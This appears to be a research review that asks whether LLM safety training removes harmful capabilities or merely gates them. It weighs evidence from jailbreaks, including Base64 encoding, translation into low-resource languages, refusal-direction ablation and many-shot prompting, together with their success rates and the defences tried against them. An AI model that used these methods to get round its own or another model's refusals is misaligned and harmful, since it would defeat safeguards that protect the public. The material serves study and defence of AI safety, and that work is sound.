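# Jailbreaks, prefill attacks and shallow safety alignment as evidence that safety training gates capabilities

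## What safety training changes and what the gating claim predicts

Developers train large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude to refuse some requests, including requests for help with weapons, fraud or malware. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers have found many kinds, such as putting the request in a rare language, filling the prompt with examples of compliance, or supplying the first words of the model's answer (a prefill), which the model then continues.

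Many researchers conclude from this that safety training leaves harmful capabilities in the model and merely gates them. Whether a capability shows depends on a condition that the training installed, and a jailbreak gets around that condition. If they are right, the danger a model poses depends largely on what it learned before it was trained to refuse, and counting its refusals doesn't measure that danger.

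### From a base model to a refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A program then draws one using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers create a base model through pretraining, in which they adjust the model's weights (its numerical parameters) until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. At this stage, they have not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests.

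Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described a training method that much later work has followed. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training the base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with good responses written by contractors. In the next stage, preference training, contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learned to score the preferred ones higher, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of high-scoring responses. Their aim was a model that follows instructions, and they prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness during training. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests. The demonstrations show refusals, the rankings place refusals above answers, and reinforcement learning makes refusals more likely. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*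 (2024) introduced a newer method for models that reason in writing before they answer. The model learns the text of the safety rules, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for applying them well.

Left to itself, reinforcement learning would push a model towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from a reference model, often the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The charge is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution, here over the next token, lies from another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in its usual form. For prompts *x* and responses *y*, training looks for the model π that maximises

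$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where *r* is the reward, π_ref the reference model and β the price of moving away from it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out which model does best on this objective. Written for a single prompt, it is

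$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with *Z* a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. So the best model is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. As long as rewards are finite, no response that the reference model could give drops to zero. Responses with equal rewards also keep their odds relative to one another. Suppose a refusal earns 10β more than an answer does. Answering becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to refusing, yet a competent harmful answer and a muddled one stand in the same proportion as before, provided the reward model dislikes them equally. This is about as pure a case of gating as one could write down.

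It is also an idealisation, because actual training stops short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. A probability above zero also shows little, since a language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, including the right answer to a question it knows nothing about. Finally, the reward acts only on prompts used in training, and the formula doesn't predict how the model will generalise to prompts unlike them.

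### Two claims and three hypotheses

The gating claim combines two claims that can fail separately. The first, survival, is that the model's capabilities remain after safety training, where a capability is something the model can do under some input or small change. The second, limited reach, is that the suppression extends only as far as the training distribution, the range of inputs and partial outputs that safety training covered. A model might keep all its capabilities and still refuse reliably in every language and format, which would contradict only the second claim. Survival alone would be false if training destroyed the capabilities but left refusals inconsistent, so that jailbreaks produced confident but worthless answers.

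That leaves three hypotheses. Under the removal hypothesis, the model no longer has the capability and must relearn it or get it from outside. Under the gating hypothesis, the capability survives, and safety training suppresses it only under some conditions. Under the disposition hypothesis, the capability also survives, but safety training has taught the model a general tendency to refuse harmful requests in whatever form they come, and this tendency sometimes fails.

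Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested whether capabilities survive fine-tuning in models small enough to examine in detail. In one task, they took a model that could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on data where the two counts always differed by the same amount. The model could pass by keeping its old count and adding a constant. Across their tasks, fine-tuning typically learned a minimal change of this sort, which they call a wrapper, on top of the old capability. Pruning a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour, as did a little retraining. Counting letters is very different from refusing to explain nerve agents, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still repeats the argument that safety fine-tuning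 often acts as a suppressive wrapper.

Pruning and retraining supply two of the five tests in the table, which sets out what each hypothesis leads one to expect.

| Test | Removal | Gating | General but fallible disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | The model may comply, but its answers contain nothing useful | Refusals lapse where safety training did not reach | Refusals mostly carry over, with scattered lapses |
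| Forced openings | The continuation is vague or wrong | A full answer follows, if training covered only responses from their first word | The model often breaks off and refuses midway |
| Edits to the model | No small edit restores the ability | A small edit restores it | A small edit may restore it |
| Answer quality | No better than from a model that never learned the material | Close to the model before safety training, less any damage from the attack | As under gating |
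| Relearning speed | About as slow as learning it new | A few steps of training | A few steps of training |

Edits to the model, answer quality and relearning speed are evidence about whether a capability survives safety training. Only unusual inputs and prefilled openings can separate gating from a general disposition to refuse, and even there the difference is one of degree. Suppose a model refuses a request in English but answers it in an odd format. On the gating view, its tendency to refuse did not extend to that format, whereas on the disposition view it did but was outweighed. Both views predict that some attacks will succeed, but neither predicts how many, so a successful attack alone cannot decide between them. The argument can also become circular, because outsiders rarely know what a leading developer's safety data contained and may call an input "outside the training distribution"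 only because the attack worked.

Patterns across many inputs are more informative, but the evidence so far is mixed. Over 96% of Ouyang and colleagues' training data was in English, yet their models sometimes followed instructions in other languages, so fine-tuning can generalize well beyond its examples. OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety scenarios outside the training distribution, and gives the example of its o1 model decoding an enciphered request, recognising the trick and refusing. But *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) found safety-trained models vulnerable to ordinary prompts that weren't written to be adversarial. That result is hard to reconcile with a general disposition, and also with gating unless the gate is very narrow.

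In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) taught smaller models to reason about safety and drew eight responses to each harmful request. In a significant fraction of the cases where a model had failed on a single try, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The prompt was the same each time, so its distance from the training distribution can't explain the difference. The models seem to have learned to refuse these requests, but only weakly. The unsafe responses were also closer to what the model would have produced before this training, which fits the claim that the earlier behavior survived it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) gives similar evidence from a model's weights. The weight change from safety fine-tuning acted mainly on unsafe inputs, as a gate should. But exaggerating that change beyond the point where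 training had stopped made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe inputs, so the training already had some effect on those attacks, but not enough.

### What counts as a success

Nearly all the evidence comes as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under an attack, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, another language model or a list of phrases. A keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as a jailbreak if it is not a block or error message from the provider, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and runs to at least ten characters. Ten characters of nonsense would pass. (The paper reports a second judge, a language model, alongside it.)

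Counting any compliance as success may be good enough for a developer who wants to know how often refusals fail. It is close to useless for testing the gating claim, because it doesn't distinguish the empty or garbled answers that removal predicts from the competent answers that gating predicts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One of its two datasets holds 330 responses to attacks on GPT-4o mini. None of them is a refusal, so a judge that looked only for refusals would have reported a 100% success rate, but only 73 (22%) were successful jailbreaks according to the human labels. The JailbreakBench judge, a language model that gives one overall verdict, did better, but about a third of the responses it counted as successful in that dataset were failures according to the human labels.

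Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge around this distinction. A model must be both willing and able to give a useful harmful answer, so their judge gives a refusal zero and scores any other response by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing it is. They compared judges with human scores between 0 and 1 on 1,361 responses. Matching refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 too high on average, while their rubric scored them 0.01 too high. Low scores still need careful interpretation, since an attack can itself make a model's answers worse.

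### Where the argument began

The gating argument goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two failure modes to explain why GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 remained vulnerable to attacks after extensive safety training. The first, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so the model understands requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. The second, competing objectives, arises because the same model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would conflict with the first two objectives.

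"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" reports tests of 30 methods on 32 requests from the developers' own safety evaluations, with every response labelled by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unaltered requests and Claude answered none. The main example of mismatched generalization was Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. When both request and answer were encoded, GPT-4 complied 34% of the time and Claude 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied 3% of the time, and 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. This contrast is the paper's best evidence for gating, because the weakness appeared only in models that had the capability. To test competing objectives, the prompts included instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 then answered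 25% of requests, but it answered none when those instructions were reversed. The strongest combination of techniques got answers to 94% of requests from GPT-4 and 81% from Claude, and it did about as well on 317 further requests that were not used to design it.

The Base64 attack depended on more than unfamiliar input. When only the request was in Base64, compliance fell to 9% for GPT-4 and to zero for Claude. If unfamiliar input fully explained the attack's success, this version should have worked nearly as well as the full one. Attacks that exploit competing objectives can make the request in plain English, and they succeed because other pressures override the refusal. That is closer to a fallible disposition to refuse than to a gate that covers only some inputs.

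Wei and colleagues partly blame the training objective for jailbreaks. It includes a KL penalty and, in the version Ouyang and colleagues preferred, a term for predicting pretraining text. Wei and colleagues describe the penalty as a pull towards the base model, but in Ouyang and colleagues' recipe it pulls towards the supervised model. If that model already refuses, the penalty helps preserve its refusals.

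The paper by Wei and colleagues offers little evidence on whether capabilities survive safety training. They counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not score quality or accuracy, remarking only that the answers often appeared informative. They had no access to the models' weights and acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes "a prominent hypothesis".

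### The claim in its 2026 form

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) state in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that reinforcement learning gives a model no new capabilities and only changes how often it uses those it has. On this view, safety training makes existing refusal behaviour more likely. The model keeps its ability to produce harmful content but uses it less often, and a suitable trigger makes that content likely again.

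Shida and colleagues ran a small experiment on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They attacked it with three known ways of framing a request, singly and together, on 70 requests in seven categories of harm. The success rate rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with all three. These rates count the categories in which the attack succeeded, so the result is a rise from one category to five in a single model. One pair of techniques also succeeded in five categories, while another succeeded in only two. Shida and colleagues explain the effect as an overload of the model's safety reasoning, but they did not measure load. They also did not check the quality of the answers or compare them with those of the model before safety training. The experiment gives some evidence that refusals which withstand one technique can fail against a combination, but one would also expect this from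 a fallible disposition.

The premise about redistribution comes chiefly from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which let models try mathematics, coding and visual reasoning problems many times. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the models they had started from overtook them with many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, but that result depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) added a few worked solutions from a teacher model, near the limit of what the model being trained could solve, before applying reinforcement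 learning. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

A more basic problem with borrowing this result is that Yue and colleagues asked whether training adds capabilities, while the survival claim requires that training remove none. If anything, their results count against Shida and colleagues, because the range of solvable problems often shrank as training went on, and the trained models stopped solving some problems that the base model could still solve in the same number of attempts. A solution that no longer appears in 256 samples may still be in the model, and may return under a different prompt or after a small edit. Finding out whether this happens with harmful capabilities after safety training requires experiments on harmful requests, with judges that read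 the answers.

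## Harmful requests translated into low-resource languages

Translation is about the simplest way to test how broadly a model's refusals generalize, because it changes a request's wording but roughly preserves its meaning. If safety training taught the model to refuse mainly in English, it should answer harmful requests in any language that it can read but that rarely appeared in that training. Researchers have concentrated on low-resource languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which have little digital text for a model to learn from.

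Yong, Menghini and Bach ran the best-known test in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used test set, into twelve languages. They gave the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled each one by hand. They labelled an answer "bypass" if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one step towards it, "reject" if the model refused, and "unclear" otherwise. Unclear answers included nonsense, misreadings of the request and descriptions of something dangerous that wouldn't help anyone do it.

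| Language | Resource level | Bypass (%) | Reject (%) | Unclear (%) | Bypass, leaving out unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Italian | High | 0.58 | 99.23 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Mandarin | High | 2.69 | 95.96 | 1.35 | 3 |
| Arabic | High | 3.65 | 93.85 | 2.50 | 4 |
| Hindi | High | 6.54 | 91.92 | 1.54 | 7 |
| Ukrainian | Mid | 2.31 | 95.96 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Hebrew | Mid | 7.12 | 91.92 | 0.96 | 7 |
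| Thai | Mid | 10.38 | 85.96 | 3.66 | 11 |
| Bengali | Mid | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 | 14 |
| Guarani | Low | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 | 47 |
| Hmong | Low | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 | 86 |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 | 49 |
| Zulu | Low | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 | 76 |

Five of the 520 requests got through in English and 276 in Zulu. The paper's headline figure of 79% is higher because a request counts as a success if it got through in any of the four low-resource languages. That is a fair measure of the risk from an attacker who can try all four, but no single language had a success rate far above half. Counted the same way, the rate was 22% for the mid-resource languages and 11% for the high-resource ones.

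If a request's success in one language had been independent of its success in the other three, the pooled figure would have been about 84%. The actual figure is not far below that, so success in one language was a fairly poor guide to success in another. Success probably depended a good deal on accidents of translation and comprehension, as well as on the subject of the request.

Yong and colleagues attribute their result to mismatched generalization, meaning that the model's capabilities extend to languages that its safety training did not cover. They also tried Base64 on the same model and got answers to 0.19% of requests, whereas Wei and colleagues had got answers to 34% from GPT-4 with a different set of requests. They suspect that OpenAI had added defences against known attacks in the meantime. If so, OpenAI had fixed one weakness but left others, as one would expect if the model refuses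 harmful requests only in the forms that developers thought to cover.

### Weak language skill as a rival explanation

The results are hard to interpret because about two thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, neither helping nor refusing. Often the model just named the language or translated the request into English. Sometimes it repeated phrases over and over, or took a request for a hacking script to be about a stage play.

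Excluding GPT-4's confused answers raises the share of bypasses for Zulu from 53% to about 76%, or 53.08 / (53.08 + 17.12). Hmong rises from 29% to 86% and overtakes Zulu. Scots Gaelic rises only from 43% to 49%, and Guarani rises from 16% to 47%. So whether GPT-4's refusals look weakest in Zulu or in Hmong depends on whether the confused answers are counted.

Neither way of counting the unclear answers is right. Keeping them in the total counts confusion as safety. Leaving them out assumes that GPT-4 would have answered the requests it garbled at the same rate as the others, and there is no particular reason to think so. Without that assumption, the share of Hmong requests GPT-4 would have answered if it had understood them all could be anywhere from 29% to 95%. The range is narrow only for Scots Gaelic, from 43% to 55%.

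The refusals have a similar problem, because Yong and colleagues counted "I don't understand this language" as a rejection. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba. It refused 43.5% of the harmful ones and 39.8% of the harmless ones, so most of those refusals probably had nothing to do with harm.

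GPT-4 refused 99% of the requests in English but at most 45% in each of the four low-resource languages, however one classifies the other responses. This drop fits the gating hypothesis: GPT-4 may have understood a Zulu request well but lacked the training to refuse it in Zulu. But weak language skill could also produce the drop. GPT-4 may have understood enough of the request to write something on the topic, but too little to notice that it was harmful. In that case, even a general disposition to refuse harmful requests would not have led it to refuse.

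A model's weak grasp of a language also makes its answers worse. Yong and colleagues report that many answers were coherent, on topic and harmful, though less detailed than those they got with a well-known English role-play jailbreak. But their standard for a bypass was low, requiring only one applicable step. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), by the same team as Souly's, describes a test of the example that Yong and colleagues had printed in shortened form. GPT-4's answer began much like the published one, but the rest was generalities of little or no use.

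A model's poor answers to harmful requests in Zulu may reflect only its poor Zulu, so they don't show that safety training removed the capability. Souly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 168 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Its accuracy was 78% in English and below 50% in Hmong or Zulu. They then tested Dolphin, a model fine-tuned by its developers to answer harmful requests. Dolphin scored close to zero on harmful requests in Zulu, although it would usually answer the same requests in English. Translation is therefore a much better test of whether refusals extend to other languages than of whether a model keeps its capabilities after safety training.

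This is clearer in smaller models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 AdvBench requests into the same four low-resource languages, gave them to Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, and counted the best of the four answers to each request. The success rate was 96.0% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% (4 of 150) by a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria of specificity and persuasiveness. Of the 50 Vicuna answers that an automatic scorer picked as best, 31 merely translated the request back into English. By the StrongREJECT criteria, Vicuna gave answers useful to an attacker for 24% of the requests in English, but for only 6% in the low-resource languages.

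These models can't do much in Zulu or Guarani, so their results don't refute a finding about GPT-4. The results suggest that the attack works only on models skilled enough in a language to give real help but not skilled enough to refuse reliably. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) similarly reports that attacks on small models in Swahili seldom succeeded, probably because the models could not write coherent Swahili. Attacks in Arabic and Korean succeeded relatively often against models built to support many languages, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2. GPT-3.5 Turbo was similarly protected from Base64 attacks because it could not read Base64.

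### Languages in which refusals held

The upper rows of the table are evidence against any simple version of the gating claim. GPT-4 let through 0.58% of requests in Italian, 2.31% in Ukrainian, 2.69% in Mandarin and 3.65% in Arabic. These languages belong to several families and use four scripts. Safety training therefore seems to have made GPT-4 respond to the meaning of a request rather than to English words, at least in languages it knew well.

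How impressive this result is depends on how much safety data OpenAI had in each language, which outsiders don't know. If the data contained thousands of refusals in Ukrainian, the result shows no generalisation. If it contained none, the result is strong evidence for a general disposition to refuse. Some transfer is plausible, since Ouyang and colleagues saw instruction-following carry over from English to other languages. Ranking the languages by resources doesn't settle the matter either, because GPT-4 let through nearly three times as many requests in Hindi as in Ukrainian, although Yong and colleagues class Hindi as the better-resourced language.

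### One refusal direction for many languages

Researchers can study the internals of open-weight models to test whether refusals in different languages have the same cause. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* using the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that suppresses refusal when removed and induces it when added. They built a set of 572 harmful prompts in 14 languages and first measured how often three small models complied with them.

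| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

WildGuard, the classifier used as the judge, only separated refusals from other answers, so the Yoruba non-refusals may well include a lot of nonsense. Still, the Korean figures show that refusals can be inconsistent even in a language with plenty of text.

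Wang and colleagues then removed the refusal direction they had found with English prompts, and compliance rose sharply in every other language where the models had refused reliably. Directions found with German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked almost as well in every language, raising compliance to nearly 90% or higher. Even in Yoruba, removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%, and adding it cut compliance to 28%. These models evidently have one refusal mechanism, which requests in some languages trigger more reliably than requests in others. If safety training had created a separate mechanism for each language, removing the English direction should have left German refusals intact.

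Wang and colleagues think that harmful requests in Yoruba rarely trigger refusal because the models do not distinguish harmful from harmless prompts clearly enough outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart. English had the highest score in all three models, as their account predicts. But in Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), although Llama complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba and hardly any in German. Qwen shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues say that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the score is a poor measure of the separation on which their explanation depends.

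Aziz and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on the same three models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven mid-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near 10% even in the low-resource group, so general confusion probably does not explain the whole gap. Aziz and colleagues computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in all the others by how far they lay along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models therefore still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, and many fell below the range in which the models normally refuse.

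To test this, Aziz and colleagues pushed the models' activations along the direction by increasing amounts. This restored refusals in many cases, though low-resource languages needed a larger push. They then trained a small classifier, on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. Without any change to the models' weights, refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose to 67.2% on average, while refusals of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%. In about two thirds of the cases where Qwen still answered a harmful request, the classifier had added the direction.

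Aziz and colleagues present this as a correction to Wang and colleagues, who blamed weak separation, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. A silhouette score depends on both how tightly the prompts cluster and the gap between the clusters, while Aziz and colleagues looked only at the order of prompts along one line. Two loosely clustered groups of prompts can overlap a good deal and still be mostly in the right order.

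Languages also share a single refusal direction only to a limited extent. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Belarusian, a close relative of Russian, behaved much like English, and removing the English direction raised compliance there to nearly 100%. Adding the English direction roughly halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik but did not bring it near zero. Removing a direction computed from Bashkir prompts barely changed compliance in English, which rose to 5.9%. These results suggest that the mechanism is not universal, since it seems to be detectable only in languages where the model already refuses, but the study covers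 one model and Ivanova had to check the machine translations through related languages.

These results partly shift the argument from gating towards a fallible disposition. The models learned to refuse what they internally represent as harmful, and translating a request into a low-resource language weakens that representation without erasing it. A defender of gating can reply that this weakening outside the main training languages is exactly what limited reach means, which leaves little difference between the two views. The experiments don't show whether harmful capabilities survive safety training, because none of them measured the quality of the harmful answers.

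### Refusal in current models

The GPT-4 figures date from June 2023, and OpenAI has long since replaced that model. The gap has nearly closed for major languages. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84% on requests that violate Anthropic's policies, with minimal differences between the seven languages tested (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian). Each of those languages has a great deal of text online, so the result has little bearing on Zulu or Hmong. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a testing exercise in which people checked the ratings, found non-English safeguards slightly behind English ones. The lag varied with the type of harm, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest.

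The gap remains wide in African languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and between 35% and 55% in the West African languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) finds low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages it covers, and higher rates for the same prompts in English. Some of that gap may come from how refusals were measured, since a second evaluator that could read longer answers without cutting them off found more refusals in the African languages.

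Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic, Llama 9.8% and Gemma 72.7%. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports average attack success rates in low-resource languages from about 1% to 37% across seven open models. A low attack success rate could mean that a model refuses well or that it barely knows the language. Gemma's result in Amharic is more informative because it refused only 14.4% of harmless requests, which shows that it could tell the two kinds of request apart. Qwen refused 5.4% of the harmless requests, about the same as its rate for harmful ones, so it either could not or did not tell them apart.

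## Prompts filled with many examples of compliance

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then puts the real request at the end. The request stays in plain English and only the text before it changes, so this method avoids a problem with translated requests, which a model may answer because it only half understands them. Researchers can also vary the number of examples to measure how many it takes to overcome a refusal.

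The attack exploits in-context learning, language models' ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word without being told to. More examples usually improve the results. During 2023, developers extended the amount of text a model can take in at once from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, which made room for hundreds of examples.

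Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, had a model without harmlessness training write the examples of compliance. They attacked Claude 2.0 with requests involving violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and regulated goods. The attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Another test used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and a third used harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult. With enough examples, Claude 2.0 adopted the bad behaviour almost completely in both. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five tested models adopt it: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

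The personality and insult tests say little about whether dangerous capabilities survive safety training, because any model can answer "yes" or be rude. The harmful requests are more relevant, but Anil and colleagues scored those responses with a classifier that only detects refusals. (Later work suggests that many-shot prompts cost a model little accuracy.)

In their most informative experiment, they asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it examples from other categories. Examples about discrimination alone did not work, but a mix of examples from all the other categories worked as well as examples about deception. Since the mix contained no examples of deception, the content of the deceptive answers must have come from the model. The failure of the discrimination examples means that a long run of compliance is not enough by itself. Most of the other categories showed the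 same pattern.

### The power law

To measure small changes in a model that still nearly always refuses, Anil and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to particular harmful responses. They found that the results followed a simple law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n\ \text{examples})\big] \;=\; C\,n^{-a} + K$$

The left side is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many requests. It is zero if the harmful response is certain and grows as the response becomes less likely. A value of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%. On the right, *n* is the number of examples and *C* sets the height of the curve. The exponent *a* sets how fast the curve falls as *n* grows, and *K* is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses. When *K* is zero, the law gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −*a* and intercept log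 *C* (the height at one example).

Suppose *K* = 0, *C* = 10 and *a* = 0.5. The value is 10/√*n*, which reaches 1 at 100 examples. If training doubles *C* to 20, the attacker needs 400 examples. If training instead halves *a* to 0.25, the attacker needs 10,000. In general the value reaches 1 at *n* = *C*^(1/*a*), so halving *a* squares the number of examples needed, while doubling *C* multiplies it by four when *a* = 0.5. To stop the attack at every prompt length, training would have to reduce the exponent *a* to zero or raise the floor *K* high enough.

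The measure works best for yes-or-no questions. A long harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so even a model that always complies gives any one wording a tiny probability. For those answers, the height of the curve is hard to interpret, and a fall may partly reflect the model picking up the style of the examples.

Anil and colleagues found similar curves on six harmless benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, which they take as some evidence that the jailbreak works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, blocking it might also damage an ability that users want. But similar curves are weak evidence of a common mechanism, because many different processes produce power laws. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have steeper curves and so needed fewer examples, which makes the attack more worrying as models improve.

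### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues then tracked the curve during safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, which made a harmful response less likely when the prompt contained no examples. Neither reduced the exponent, so each additional example kept raising the probability of a harmful response at about the same rate as before.

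They also trained models directly against the attack. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to attacks with up to ten examples, and tested it on attacks with up to 30. In another, they included such attacks in the reinforcement learning of a smaller Claude 2.0 model. In both experiments, the intercept rose, but the exponent stayed about the same and the floor *K* did not change significantly.

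This is expected if safety training lowers the probability of harmful answers and changes nothing else, which matches the ideal result of reinforcement learning that Korbak and colleagues derived. Developers can make the reduction as large as they like, but the model keeps the behaviour, and a prompt can still bring it back.

The result fits less well with the idea that suppression stops at the edge of the training distribution. Attacks with up to ten examples were inside that distribution, yet Anil and colleagues describe no flat stretch at the start of the curve. The training seems to have added resistance that enough examples could overcome, which is close to a general but fallible disposition. Another of their tests supports this reading. On requests about deception, with 205 examples in the prompt, a written warning before and after the user's text cut the attack success rate from 61%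 to 2%. Claude 2.0 had evidently not lost its tendency to refuse, since a short warning could restore it. Demonstrations of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced the rate only to 54%.

### A study that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, although Panickssery also co-wrote the earlier paper. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. The slope became much flatter on all four test sets.

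| | Claude 2.0 experiments | Llama 3.1 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training against the attack | Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning on about 4,000 items |
| Examples in each training attack | Up to 10 | 8 to 49 for harmful questions, 8 to 65 for insults |
| Examples in each test attack | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Effect on the intercept | Raised | Small |
| Effect on the slope | Largely unchanged | Flattened, and on three of four test sets eliminated |

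Two language models judged the responses to the longest attacks. On one set of harmful questions, they rated 54% to 56% of the original model's responses appropriate, and 98% of the fine-tuned model's. For insults, the figure rose from 3% or 4% to at least 97%. The fine-tuned model learned a harmless task from examples as well as the original did, and it refused fewer innocent requests that looked dangerous. So developers can block the attack without destroying in-context learning, at least in a small model.

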